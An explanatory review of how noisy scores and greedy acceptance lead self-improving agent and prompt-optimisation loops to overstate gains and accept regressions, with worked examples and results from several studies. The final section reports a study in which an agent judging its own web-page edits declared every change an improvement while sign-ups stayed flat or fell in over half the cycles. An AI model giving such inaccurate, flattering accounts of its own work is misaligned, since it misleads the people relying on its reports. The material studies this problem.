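Accelerate Bench, the program-optimisation benchmark mentioned earlier, separates measurement noise from variation in the agents' work. Its verifier scored the unmodified program for each of the 32 tasks once, and the apparent speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the baseline. The researchers also froze 173 programs that two agents had submitted and scored each one twice more. An agent's overall score, the average percentage of running time saved, varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points even though the programs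 hadn't changed. Fresh runs of the agents varied more, by 2.5 and 4.4 points, because the agents also found different optimisations.

The verifier judged ten of the 173 frozen programs correct at some times and incorrect at others. Seven had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the verifier often draws new inputs, so a program could pass on one set and fail on another. The other three once failed to run.

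Timing noise can become much larger relative to the runtime as a program gets faster. In repeated timings of one task, *Accelerate Bench* reports a typical variation of 3.5% for the original program and 34% for an optimised version that was about 25 times faster. One likely reason is that a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short run. A delay of 0.05 seconds adds 0.5% to a ten-second run but 12.5% to a 0.4-second run.

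Differences between machines can also be mistaken for differences between programs. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) retimed the reference solutions of three benchmarks, which are supposed to be faster than the original code, on several machines. All three benchmarks contained solutions that were slower than the original on at least one machine. With the new timings, only 11 tasks in SWE-Perf still met their benchmark's entry rule, compared with 411 in SWE-fficiency. SWE-Perf had accepted gains just above 5%, measured with ordinary unit tests, so the main problem was the small size of the gains rather than unusually noisy machines.

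The overall score in *SWE-fficiency* (2025) varied by less than 0.5% across three runs, but that score combines hundreds of tasks whose individual errors largely cancel. An agent optimising one program in a loop has to judge changes by that program's timing alone.

### An untrained model that appeared to learn

Average scores hide which problems a model has gained and which it has lost, so researchers increasingly compare results problem by problem. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan et al., 2026) shows how easily noise can make such a comparison misleading. The paper studies methods in which a language model, here Qwen3-8B, trains on its own answers. It evaluates a frozen copy of the model in exactly the same way as the trained models, so any gain or loss the frozen copy shows must be measurement error.

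A frozen model answered the same 200 maths problems twice, giving one answer per problem at temperature 0. Between the two runs, 6 answers changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. Someone who believed the model had been trained between runs would have concluded that the training did more harm than good.

Batching caused most of the changes in the frozen model's verdicts. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) changed between two evaluations, compared with 4 (2%) when the researchers sent requests one at a time. They couldn't eliminate the remaining changes, possibly because the server was also handling other customers' requests. It worked better to sample 128 answers per problem and count a change only if the share of correct answers moved clearly from one side of 50% to the other. By that measure, the model lost one problem and gained none.

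A statistic meant to detect new abilities also failed. It takes the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and reports the share that the trained model solves at least once. On a set of 60 competition problems, the original model left 25 unsolved in one evaluation, then solved 7 of those 25 in another, so it scored 0.28 for new abilities without any training. Models trained on their own answers scored between 0.167 and 0.364, while comparisons of the original model with itself produced values from 0 to 0.364.

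The statistic fails because a model can miss a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

Each of the seven apparent discoveries rested on a single correct answer, so an obvious repair was to require two. This brought the false rate to zero for that pair of evaluations. But every training run began with an evaluation of the untrained model, so the study had 11 of them, which form 110 ordered pairs. Across all the pairs, the repaired statistic averaged 0.058 and went as high as 0.136. One self-training method had scored 0.048, which looks like a small gain if the noise floor is zero but is no better than chance if the floor is 0.058. Estimates of the floor were also noisy, ranging from 0.022 to 0.098 depending on which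 four evaluations were used, and it took nine evaluations to get consistently within 0.02 of the estimate from all 11.

Xu and colleagues replaced the statistic with a separate test for each problem, comparing the trained model's 128 attempts with all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. The test showed no improvements when they substituted a set of the untrained model's attempts for the trained model's, but it could still detect real improvements. Of 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11, while self-training improved results on at most 2.

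Some of the losses were also real. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, models trained with two self-training methods failed 106 and 88 problems that the original model had solved, while the frozen copy failed about 8. In the run with 106 losses, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, so a loop that checked only the average would have recorded an improvement. The study covers one small model and three rounds of training, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

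### Comparing a system with itself

The frozen model is an example of a general way to measure a noise floor, which web companies call an A/A test. An engineer submits an unchanged copy of the incumbent as if it were a new candidate and records how much the two scores differ. After enough repetitions, the differences show what the loop would report for an edit that does nothing. A few details decide whether the result can be trusted:

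- Both copies should go through everything a real candidate goes through, including the build, the model server and any competition for the machine. Timing a program alone on a quiet evening gives a floor that is too low for a loop that runs ten at once.
- The two copies should take turns, as the original and optimised programs do in Accelerate Bench. If the copy that runs later is consistently faster, perhaps because its data is already in memory, the procedure has a bias as well as noise.
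- The comparison should use the same statistic as the loop. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes five reruns of a set of metrics on one unchanged object, a tool for interpreting neural networks. One metric varied by 3% to 6%, while another varied by 16% to 39% in some settings.
- The engineer should repeat the comparison after large improvements.

The number of repetitions matters more than it may seem. For normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere in these ranges:

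| Runs of the unchanged system | 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 times |

Some methods can estimate noise precisely with fewer runs. *LoopTitan* combines the spread from six or seven models, each run three times, assuming that all the models are about equally noisy. For pass rates, Wang recommends measuring the variation on each question and averaging it, instead of comparing the overall scores of a few runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. Wang's method works only if the errors on different questions are independent, so it would miss variation caused by a slow server that affects a whole run or by an unlucky training seed.

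Comparing a system with itself doesn't measure the error from the choice of tasks, which has to be estimated with the standard-error formula. A low noise floor also doesn't prove that a metric can detect a real change, since a broken scorer that always returns 70% has no noise. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by including the model trained on a stronger model's answers, because they expected that model to improve.

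## How selection turns noise into accepted regressions

Measurement error that averages zero over all candidates doesn't average zero over the candidates that a loop keeps. The measured gain of a candidate is

Δ̂ = Δ + ε

where Δ is its true gain over the incumbent and ε is the error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A loop that keeps the highest values of Δ̂ keeps more than its share of positive errors, so the gains it records are too large on average. This bias, the winner's curse, arises even if the measurement itself is unbiased.

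Harrison and March (1984) analysed the effect in human decisions in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*. Smith and Winkler (2006) renamed it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave a simple example. Someone chooses between three options that are all worth zero, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

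The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because an option that is far better than the others can be picked without luck. In the figures Smith and Winkler (2007) published to correct an error in their simulation, the disappointment falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are 1 apart in true value, and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

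If all the options are equally good, picking the one that scored highest by luck inflates the measured result but doesn't cause a regression. A loop regresses only if some of its proposals are harmful and outscore the incumbent by luck.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes edits whose true effects on accuracy follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 1 point. Most edits are slightly harmful, and about 16% are improvements. This is a reasonable model of a loop that has already made the easy gains, since in most of Hu and Tang's settings, the large majority of rewrites after the first round made the system worse. The error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the loop uses greedy acceptance.

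Out of 1,000 proposals, 159 are improvements and 841 are regressions. The loop accepts 90 of the improvements and 286 of the regressions, or 376 proposals (38%). So 76% of the accepted changes are regressions. On average, the accepted changes appear to gain 2.2 points but actually lose about 0.7.

The true figure follows from a standard formula for the best estimate of a true effect, given its noisy measurement:

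expected Δ = μ + h² (Δ̂ − μ), with h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here μ is the mean true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the error. The ratio h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between proposals. (Breeders use the same ratio to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will reach its offspring.) In the example h² is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so only a tenth of a candidate's lead over the average proposal is real. A measured gain of 2.2 points is 3.2 above the average of −1, and a tenth of that lead is 0.32, so the expected true effect is −1 + 0.32, or −0.68 points.

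Averaging nine repeats of each measurement cuts the error from 3 points to 1 if the errors are independent. This raises h² to 0.5, and the loop accepts 24% of proposals. On average, the accepted changes appear to gain 0.83 points and actually lose about 0.08. The loss is much smaller than without averaging, but more than half of the accepted changes are still regressions, and the loop runs nine times as many evaluations and still ends up slightly worse than where it started.

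### The best threshold

Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which ignores what is known about the proposals. If most of them are harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be a lucky regression than a real improvement. A candidate is worth accepting when its expected true effect is positive. Setting the formula above to zero and solving for Δ̂ gives the threshold:

τ* = −μ e² / s²

The threshold rises with the average harm of a proposal (−μ) and the error variance (e²), and falls as the variance of the true effects (s²) grows. In the example, it is 1 × 9 / 1 = 9 points with single measurements and 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 point with nine repeats.

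| Error | Threshold | Proposals accepted | Measured gain | True change | Accepted changes that are regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0 | 38% | +2.2 | −0.68 | 76% |
| 3 points | 9 | 0.08% | +9.9 | +0.09 | 46% |
| 1 point | 0 | 24% | +0.83 | −0.08 | 55% |
| 1 point | 1 | 8% | +1.6 | +0.32 | 34% |
| None | 0 | 16% | +0.53 | +0.53 | 0% |

With an error of 1 point and an acceptance threshold of 1 point, the true gain from accepted changes averages about 0.3 points, but a third of those changes are regressions.

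With an error of 3 points, the correct threshold is so high that the loop accepts about one proposal in 1,300 and gains almost nothing. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would be too lenient. It would require a measured gain of 4.9 points, and the changes that passed would still lose 0.28 points on average. The test limits how often a candidate with no effect passes, but its threshold isn't adjusted for how rare good candidates are. The remedy is to reduce the error by repeating each measurement. Nine repeats take nine times as many evaluations, but the loop with the smaller error still gains about 40 times as much per evaluation when each loop uses its best threshold.

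As Hu and Tang note, greedy acceptance is the best rule in this model only if the average proposal has no effect (μ = 0). If the average proposal helps, the formula gives a negative threshold, so it can be best to accept a candidate that scored slightly worse. The formula also assumes that μ and s are known, that candidates' errors are independent, and that the only aim is to improve the next version, whatever the effect on later rounds.

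### More candidates per round

For loops that generate several candidates each round, Hu and Tang derive how much the top scorer's measured gain overstates its true gain, on average:

overstatement = (1 − h_w²) σ_w κ_K + E[c]

- K is the number of candidates in the round.
- σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round. It equals √(s² + e_η²), where e_η is the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between candidates.
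- h_w² equals s² / σ_w², the share of the variation within a round that is real.
- κ_K is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.
- c is the error that all the candidates share, for example because the incumbent they are compared with had an unlucky run. E[c] is its average, which is zero if the loop draws new test items every round.

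The product σ_w κ_K is the winner's average lead over the typical candidate in its round, and 1 − h_w² is the fraction of that lead due to luck. With three equally good options and an error of 1, the formula gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85. In the worked example, with an error of 3 points, none of it shared between candidates, the overstatement is 0.9 × 3.16 × 1.03 = 2.9 points for four candidates and 5.0 points for sixteen. More candidates give the loop more chances to find both a good edit and a large positive error, and the errors here vary three times as much as the edits.

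The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. That is why it gives zero for a single candidate, even though a single candidate that passes greedy acceptance appears 2.9 points better than it is. Requiring a positive score is itself a form of selection. Including that step changes the result for four candidates as well:

| Candidates per round | Rounds with an acceptance | Measured gain per acceptance | True change per acceptance | True change per round |
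|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | +2.2 | −0.68 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 85% | +2.8 | −0.62 | −0.52 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | +4.6 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

The accepted changes get slightly less harmful as the number of candidates rises. But the loop accepts a change in almost every round, so with four candidates it regresses twice as fast as with one.

These figures assume that each candidate's error is independent. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the error variance was shared, because all the candidates were compared with the same incumbent on the same items. Shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins the round, but an unlucky score for the incumbent can make every candidate look like an improvement.

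### When the real improvements run out

Early in a run, the system has obvious faults, and some of the agent's edits help a lot. Later, good edits become rare and their gains are small. The next table shows one candidate per round at three stages, with an error of 3 points throughout.

| Stage | Mean true effect | Spread of true effects | Proposals accepted | Measured gain | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
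| Early | 0 | 3 | 50% | +3.4 | +1.7 |
| Later | −1 | 1 | 38% | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| Exhausted | −1 | 0 | 37% | +2.1 | −1.0 |

Real improvements disappear between the last two stages, yet the acceptance rate and the measured gains hardly change, because noise alone is enough to keep both high. An engineer reading the log of accepted changes would have little reason to stop the run.

Hu and Tang prove that in the exhausted stage, if every proposal has the same harmful effect μ and greedy acceptance lets one through in a fraction p of rounds, true performance falls by |μ| × p per round on average, even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. In the table's last row, this is 1 × 0.37, or 0.37 points per round. Larger test sets reduce p, and more candidates per round increase it. Hu and Tang compare this to population genetics, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance.

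The same drift occurs in the worked example, even though a few proposals do help. In 20 rounds with one candidate each, the loop accepts seven or eight changes. Their measured gains add up to about 16 points, but true accuracy falls by about 5 points.

The result assumes that the loop draws fresh test items every round and scores both the incumbent and the candidates on them. It also assumes that the errors and the effects of proposals keep the same distribution from round to round. That can't hold forever, since a system that keeps getting worse will presumably become easier to improve. Hu and Tang therefore describe the result as local, meaning it applies as long as those conditions last.

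Fresh items also make the decline easy to detect. The incumbent's new score in each round is unbiased because the incumbent was not selected using those items. Plotting these scores would show the 5-point fall, whereas adding up the gains measured at each acceptance would show a 16-point rise.

### Keeping the incumbent's lucky score

Most loops score every candidate on the same selection set rather than drawing fresh items, and they often store the incumbent's score instead of measuring it again. Each version's score then keeps its error from the choice of items for the rest of the run.

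Suppose an incumbent and 100 successive candidates are all equally good, and each one's score has an independent error of 3 points. If the loop measured both versions afresh in every round, it would accept about 50 candidates. If it stores the scores instead, each candidate has to beat the highest score so far, which gets harder as the run goes on, and on average only about four succeed. The last one accepted has a score about 7.5 points above its true accuracy, and the loop never corrects this error.

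*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a common description of greedy acceptance as a long series of uncorrected significance tests on one small dataset. On this view, false acceptances accumulate at a rate set by the noise, whether or not any real improvements exist. This is accurate if new random error enters both the candidate's and the incumbent's scores in every round, for example because the agent answers differently each time and the loop re-runs the incumbent. If the scores are fixed, false acceptances become rarer as the incumbent's score rises.

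Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Every later comparison subtracts the incumbent's score, so if that score is 5 points too high, a candidate must beat the incumbent's true performance by 5 points, through real improvement or luck, just to tie. The inflation acts as an acceptance threshold that nobody chose. In the worked example, an incumbent inflated by 5 points would cut the acceptance rate from 38% to 3%, and the average loss per accepted change from 0.68 points to 0.28. It would also cut the chance of accepting an edit that truly gains 2 points from 75% to 16%.

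These figures assume that a candidate's error is independent of the incumbent's. A candidate that changes only a few words of the incumbent's prompt will give many of the same answers to the same questions, so it may share most of the incumbent's error. In that case, the hidden threshold is much lower.

When most proposals are harmful, an accidental threshold may help more than it hurts. In an exploratory comparison with three runs per condition, Hu and Tang found that drawing a fresh selection set every round raised the number of acceptances from 16 to 33. The final true gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with a reused set. The runs with fresh sets also had fewer valid candidates per round, so the sets may not explain the whole difference.

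A mathematical result supports this. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a simple loop that improves a string of ones and zeros, scored by the number of ones before the first zero. In each round, the loop copies the current string, flips a few bits of the copy at random, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. Noise sometimes flips bits just before scoring, so the loop receives the score of a slightly different string.

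Antipov and Doerr proved that if the loop stores the incumbent's first score, it can find the best string in a number of rounds proportional to n², where n is the length of the string, even when noise affects a constant fraction of evaluations. If the loop rescores the incumbent every round, it can tolerate only noise rates of about (log n)/n², which is tiny for a long string. They ran both versions on strings of 512 bits, with noise that flipped one bit per evaluation on average. The version that stored scores found the best string, while the version that rescored the incumbent had reached less than 10% of the maximum score when it hit the limit on rounds.

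A good incumbent has few ways to improve and many ways to get worse. Each new measurement can make its score too low, and then almost any copy can replace it. If the loop stores the score instead, the score can be wrong only once per accepted version. When a stored score is too high, the loop recovers by finding a string whose true score is that high.

It's not clear how far this carries over to agents. The proof relies on random changes having larger effects than the noise, so that a string whose true score is as high as the inflated one is always nearby. But in the worked example, the noise is three times as large as the spread of true effects. The re-scoring version also compared only the latest measurement of the incumbent, and averaging all its measurements would reduce the error. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) gives the usual argument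 for measuring the incumbent again, which is that a search can get stuck for a long time after one lucky score because every candidate looks worse.

### Overfitting to a reused set

The errors described so far are independent of what the agent proposes. But if the agent sees the scores and uses them to decide what to try next, its proposals can become fitted to the particular items in the selection set.

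How much this matters depends on how the agent uses the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden set of answers. If an entrant chooses k different sets of answers to n yes-or-no questions before seeing any scores, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k.

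An entrant who combines the scores can do far more damage. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that involves no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k sets of completely random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the resulting bias is proportional to √(k / n). For 400 random submissions and 4,000 questions, the best single submission scores about 52% and the vote scores about 57%, though both would score 50% on new questions.

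Blum and Hardt's proposed remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin, so the entrant learns nothing from submissions that fail. Each success makes the next one harder, so the attack can succeed only about log k times, and its bias falls back to roughly √(log k / n). The bound guaranteed for any entrant is looser, about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

They suggest that this also explains why reusing a test set often does less harm than expected. People who use it only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. In a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items, the differences between public scores and scores on a separate private set were no larger than chance would produce.

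Greedy acceptance resembles the Ladder without the margin, as long as the agent learns only whether each candidate was accepted. Many agents learn more. An agent that reads every score can combine the scores as the attack does, and one that sees which items failed can write a prompt or program that handles those items specifically. The selection sets are also much smaller than a competition's. With 16 items, one lucky answer raises the score by more than 6 percentage points.

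To find out how often a search ends up with a worse version than one it had already accepted, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed published data on hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings for a machine-learning model. They define *overtuning* as

overtuning = true error of the current incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent so far

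The winner's curse can cause two separate problems, inflated scores and overtuning. Overtuning requires the search to have replaced a better version with a worse one. If every score is 5 points too high, the ranking is still right, so there is no overtuning.

Across seven collections of tuning runs, about 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the search finished with settings worse than the first ones it tried. These figures exclude runs in which tuning never improved test performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed it in more than half of their runs.

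The estimates may be somewhat too high, because "true" error here is measured on a separate test set, which is also noisy. Picking the earlier incumbent with the lowest test error therefore creates a small winner's curse. But all these runs used random search or a fixed grid, so the proposals couldn't adapt to the scores. Schneider and colleagues cite a comparison on 64 datasets in which a search method that learns from earlier scores inflated its validation results more than random search did, though it found settings that performed slightly better on the test data. The inflation from adapting to the scores grew with the number of rounds and could persist even with large validation sets.

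## What happens in agent loops that keep whatever scores better

In an agent loop, unlike in those tuning runs, a language model writes each proposal, usually after reading about earlier failures. To see where such a loop goes wrong, an experimenter needs both the score the loop acts on and a more accurate score that the loop never receives for each version.

### How often a proposal helps

Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a date or a person, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question."

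In each round, the model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, fixed for the whole run, and applied greedy acceptance. The experimenters also scored versions on 600 held-out items, enough to measure a candidate's gain with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

Some runs scored every candidate on the held-out items, including the ones the loop rejected. On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task. Average losses from these later rewrites ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points, and a few rewrites were disastrous. Larger models didn't propose much better changes. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote instructions for a 1.5-billion-parameter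 one, 9% to 20% of its later rewrites helped.

Autoresearch loops also run short of good ideas. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, in which agents try to improve the code behind published machine-learning results. In the first two iterations, 70% of the changes improved the score. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, and the average improvement had shrunk from 3.6% to 0.3%. The 70% and 43% figures include any change that scored higher than the version it was compared with, so if the scores are noisy, the share of real improvements late in these runs may be well below 43%.

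### Reported gains and real ones

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running their main experiment. For each selection-set size, they ran eight new loops of 20 rounds in each of four combinations of model and task. The table gives averages in percentage points. "Overstatement" is the final version's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
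|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The loops overstated their final accuracy by 13 to 20 points when they selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when they selected on 256. On TREC, the larger selection set also led to better instructions. On GSM8K, the difference in true gain between the two set sizes was within the noise, and on Banking77 the loops made no real progress with either.

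The loops also accepted regressions. With 16 items, 19 of the 69 accepted changes (28%) lowered held-out accuracy. The share was no smaller with 256 items (49 of 150, or 33%), but large losses were less common. With 256 items, 11% of accepted changes lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points, compared with 19% with 16 items. Many of the smaller losses may not be real, because 1.8 points is about the standard error of the held-out measurement.

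These shares are much lower than the 76% in the previous section's worked example, partly because the first rewrites on TREC did help. Another reason may be lock-in, the possible effect in which a lucky incumbent becomes hard to replace. When a loop with 16 items replaced an incumbent it had already selected on those items, the measured gain overstated the true gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that the winner's-curse model predicts for fresh items. For changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier selection had inflated the incumbent's score, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, although the prediction was off by about six points on Banking77.

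Hu and Tang took candidates from earlier runs and replayed each decision with 16 freshly drawn items. The greedy rule accepted a change 44% of the time, 58% of the accepted changes were harmful, and the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. This matches the steady decline that the theory predicts when items are fresh and most proposals are harmful. The candidates came from loops with 256 items, so the replay isn't perfectly comparable to the full runs, but it also suggests that reusing a small set can prevent some regressions even while it inflates the score.

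Loops with 16 items were predicted in advance to end up worse than they started on Banking77. In three exploratory runs, accuracy had fallen by an average of 5.4 points, and all five accepted changes had been harmful. The prediction failed in the eight new runs, where the average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four runs ended below their starting accuracy. The earlier loss had not been statistically significant either. The exploratory runs also showed the model mistakes from the selection set itself, while the new runs took them from a separate pool.

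The false report recurred in the new Banking77 runs, where the score on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy stayed about the same. An engineer who read only the log would have thought the run was successful.

### Starting from a good prompt

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and a large early gain can hide what the loop does afterwards. With the newer model Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced essentially all of the final gain, and later rounds added nothing on average. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced.

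They also tested two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA's pool of prompts grows as it runs, while MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and then searches it for the best one. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the gain on the selection set, then the gain on the 600 held-out items, both in percentage points.

| Optimiser and starting point | Task | 16 items: reported, true | 256 items: reported, true |
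|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, good instruction | TREC | +14.8, −1.5 | +6.0, +4.6 |
| | Banking77 | +11.7, +0.2 | +3.6, +2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | +45.0, +18.5 | +17.0, +19.0 |
| | Banking77 | +22.5, +3.7 | +4.5, +0.8 |
| GEPA, good prompt | TREC | +25.0, +1.6 | +3.0, +0.8 |
| | Banking77 | +25.0, +4.1 | +3.7, +1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | +11.2, +5.8 | +12.1, +11.4 |
| | Banking77 | +5.0, −1.6 | +2.5, +0.1 |

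With 16 items, the simple loop starting from the good instruction reported gains of 12 to 15 points, but the true changes were indistinguishable from zero. On TREC, only 5% of the rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite lost 14 points. These averages cover eight runs. The experimenters decided to add the last four after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

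GEPA's reports were even further off, because it compares so many prompts. In the runs that started from one sentence, its pool held 91 prompts when it used 16 validation items but only 9 when it used 256. With only 16 items, luck probably contributes a lot to the best of 91 scores.

Yet GEPA's true gains with 16 items were about as large as with 256. Both versions had the same budget of 2,250 evaluations, and a smaller validation set left more of it for writing and testing new prompts. The extra search apparently made up for the poorer selection. So an optimiser can report a wildly inflated score and still return a prompt as good as the one it would have found with a more careful check. (The published results for GEPA come from separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't affect them.)

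MIPROv2 couldn't make the same trade, because it chose from nearly the same list of instructions in both cases. On TREC, the larger set roughly doubled its true gain, and all five runs improved. On Banking77 with 16 items, it accepted a small regression. The prompts it returned were on average 1.6 points worse than the original (standard error 0.9 points), while its own scores showed a 5-point gain.

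On GSM8K, the model already solved 95% of the problems, so there was almost nothing left to gain. In a shorter run with 16 items, GEPA reported an improvement of 6.2 points but returned a prompt that was 0.9 points worse.

All these experiments optimised short written instructions for tasks with a single right answer, and the largest model used to write proposals had 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang didn't test agents that write code or use tools. They expect the winner's curse to be larger for agents whose results also vary from run to run, if the proposals are otherwise similar.

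### Promoting changes after the gains have stopped

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model proposes a change, usually to the agent's prompt. The loop tries the change on 50 questions, then on another 100, and accepts it if accuracy on the 100 doesn't fall. Because the loop uses those 100 questions to decide which changes to keep, they are part of its selection set, although Nakajima calls them held-out.

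The loop ran five times, each time on a different random split of the same pool of 500 questions. Four runs improved accuracy on the 100 questions by 5 to 10 points, and the fifth improved it by 1. The fifth run had little room to improve because the agent began with six wrong answers out of 50. That run still accepted six changes, more than any other.

Five of those six changes were prompt edits. The table compares them with the four edits accepted in the most successful run. "7 gained, 6 lost" means seven answers changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong.

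| Accepted edit | Weakest run | Strongest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 gained, 6 lost (+1) | 8 gained, 0 lost (+8) |
| 2 | 9 gained, 2 lost (+7) | 6 gained, 1 lost (+5) |
| 3 | 13 gained, 4 lost (+9) | 9 gained, 1 lost (+8) |
| 4 | 5 gained, 5 lost (0) | 11 gained, 1 lost (+10) |
| 5 | 7 gained, 6 lost (+1) | |

The answering model's score varies by roughly 2 to 4 points between runs, so the weakest run's last two edits had no measurable benefit. They passed because the acceptance threshold was zero and a tie counted as success. Across the five runs, this final check accepted 14 of the 16 candidates that reached it. Most rejections came earlier, on the 50 questions.

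The rows may compare each version with the original agent. Nakajima describes each row as a comparison with the version just before it, and explains that the gains don't add up because later edits reworked the same questions. But in both runs, the last row is identical to the comparison between the final agent and the original, including the number of answers gained and lost. If every row is a comparison with the original, the fourth edit, which the loop accepted, took the weakest run from 9 points above its starting accuracy back to where it started.

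Under either interpretation, the run ended below its best score. The original agent answered 78 of the 100 questions correctly. A later version, with a change to how the agent ranks the messages it retrieves, answered 85, and the final version answered 79. Some of that drop may be noise, since 85 was an unusually high score. Nakajima reports the final result for every run instead of the best one, which avoids adding another winner's curse.

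### An agent that judges its own work

In the experiments so far, the selection items were a fair but small sample of the true objective. A loop can also go wrong without any random error. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on four features: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps in the process and the length of the text. It used the same random numbers throughout a run, so an unchanged page always got the same result.

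The agent couldn't reach the simulator. Its containers ran on a separate network, and the experimenters checked before each run that it had no access. The experiment compared three verifiers:

- The agent's own report. The loop accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit should help.
- A stronger language model, which read the complete files, the latest edit and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject changes by default, and warned that decorative additions could make a page heavier and reduce sign-ups.
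- The simulator itself. The loop accepted a change only if the number of sign-ups rose.

Each of the three verifiers controlled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent said its change was an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

The first run that relied on the agent's own report went as follows, starting from 33 sign-ups:

| Accepted change | Sign-ups afterwards |
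|---|---|
| Remove two early steps from the process | 47 |
| Write a new headline and add a clear sign-up button | 95 |
| Remove a verification step | 104 |
| Add text above the button about other people using the service | 98 |
| Add an email field to the landing page | 97 |
| Add a testimonial from a named customer | 91 |

The log recorded six improvements, but the last three changes were regressions. The agent presumably suggested them because all three are common advice for web pages. The large problems had been easy to recognise and fix, but once they were gone, the agent couldn't tell which of its reasonable ideas would work. The other two runs with this verifier followed the same pattern. On average, sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to 77.

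The stronger model judged changes better but still accepted 40% of the regressions and rejected 37.5% of the improvements. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean and easy to follow, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, on the grounds that they might have broken some links. The runs it controlled peaked at 100 sign-ups on average and ended at 87.

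When the simulator decided which changes to accept, the runs ended at an average of 113. These runs could not contain false acceptances, because the simulator was also the measure of success. In three extra runs, the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted its change, not how many sign-ups the change had produced. Those runs ended at an average of 110, so the advantage seems to have come from blocking bad changes rather than from giving the agent more detailed feedback.

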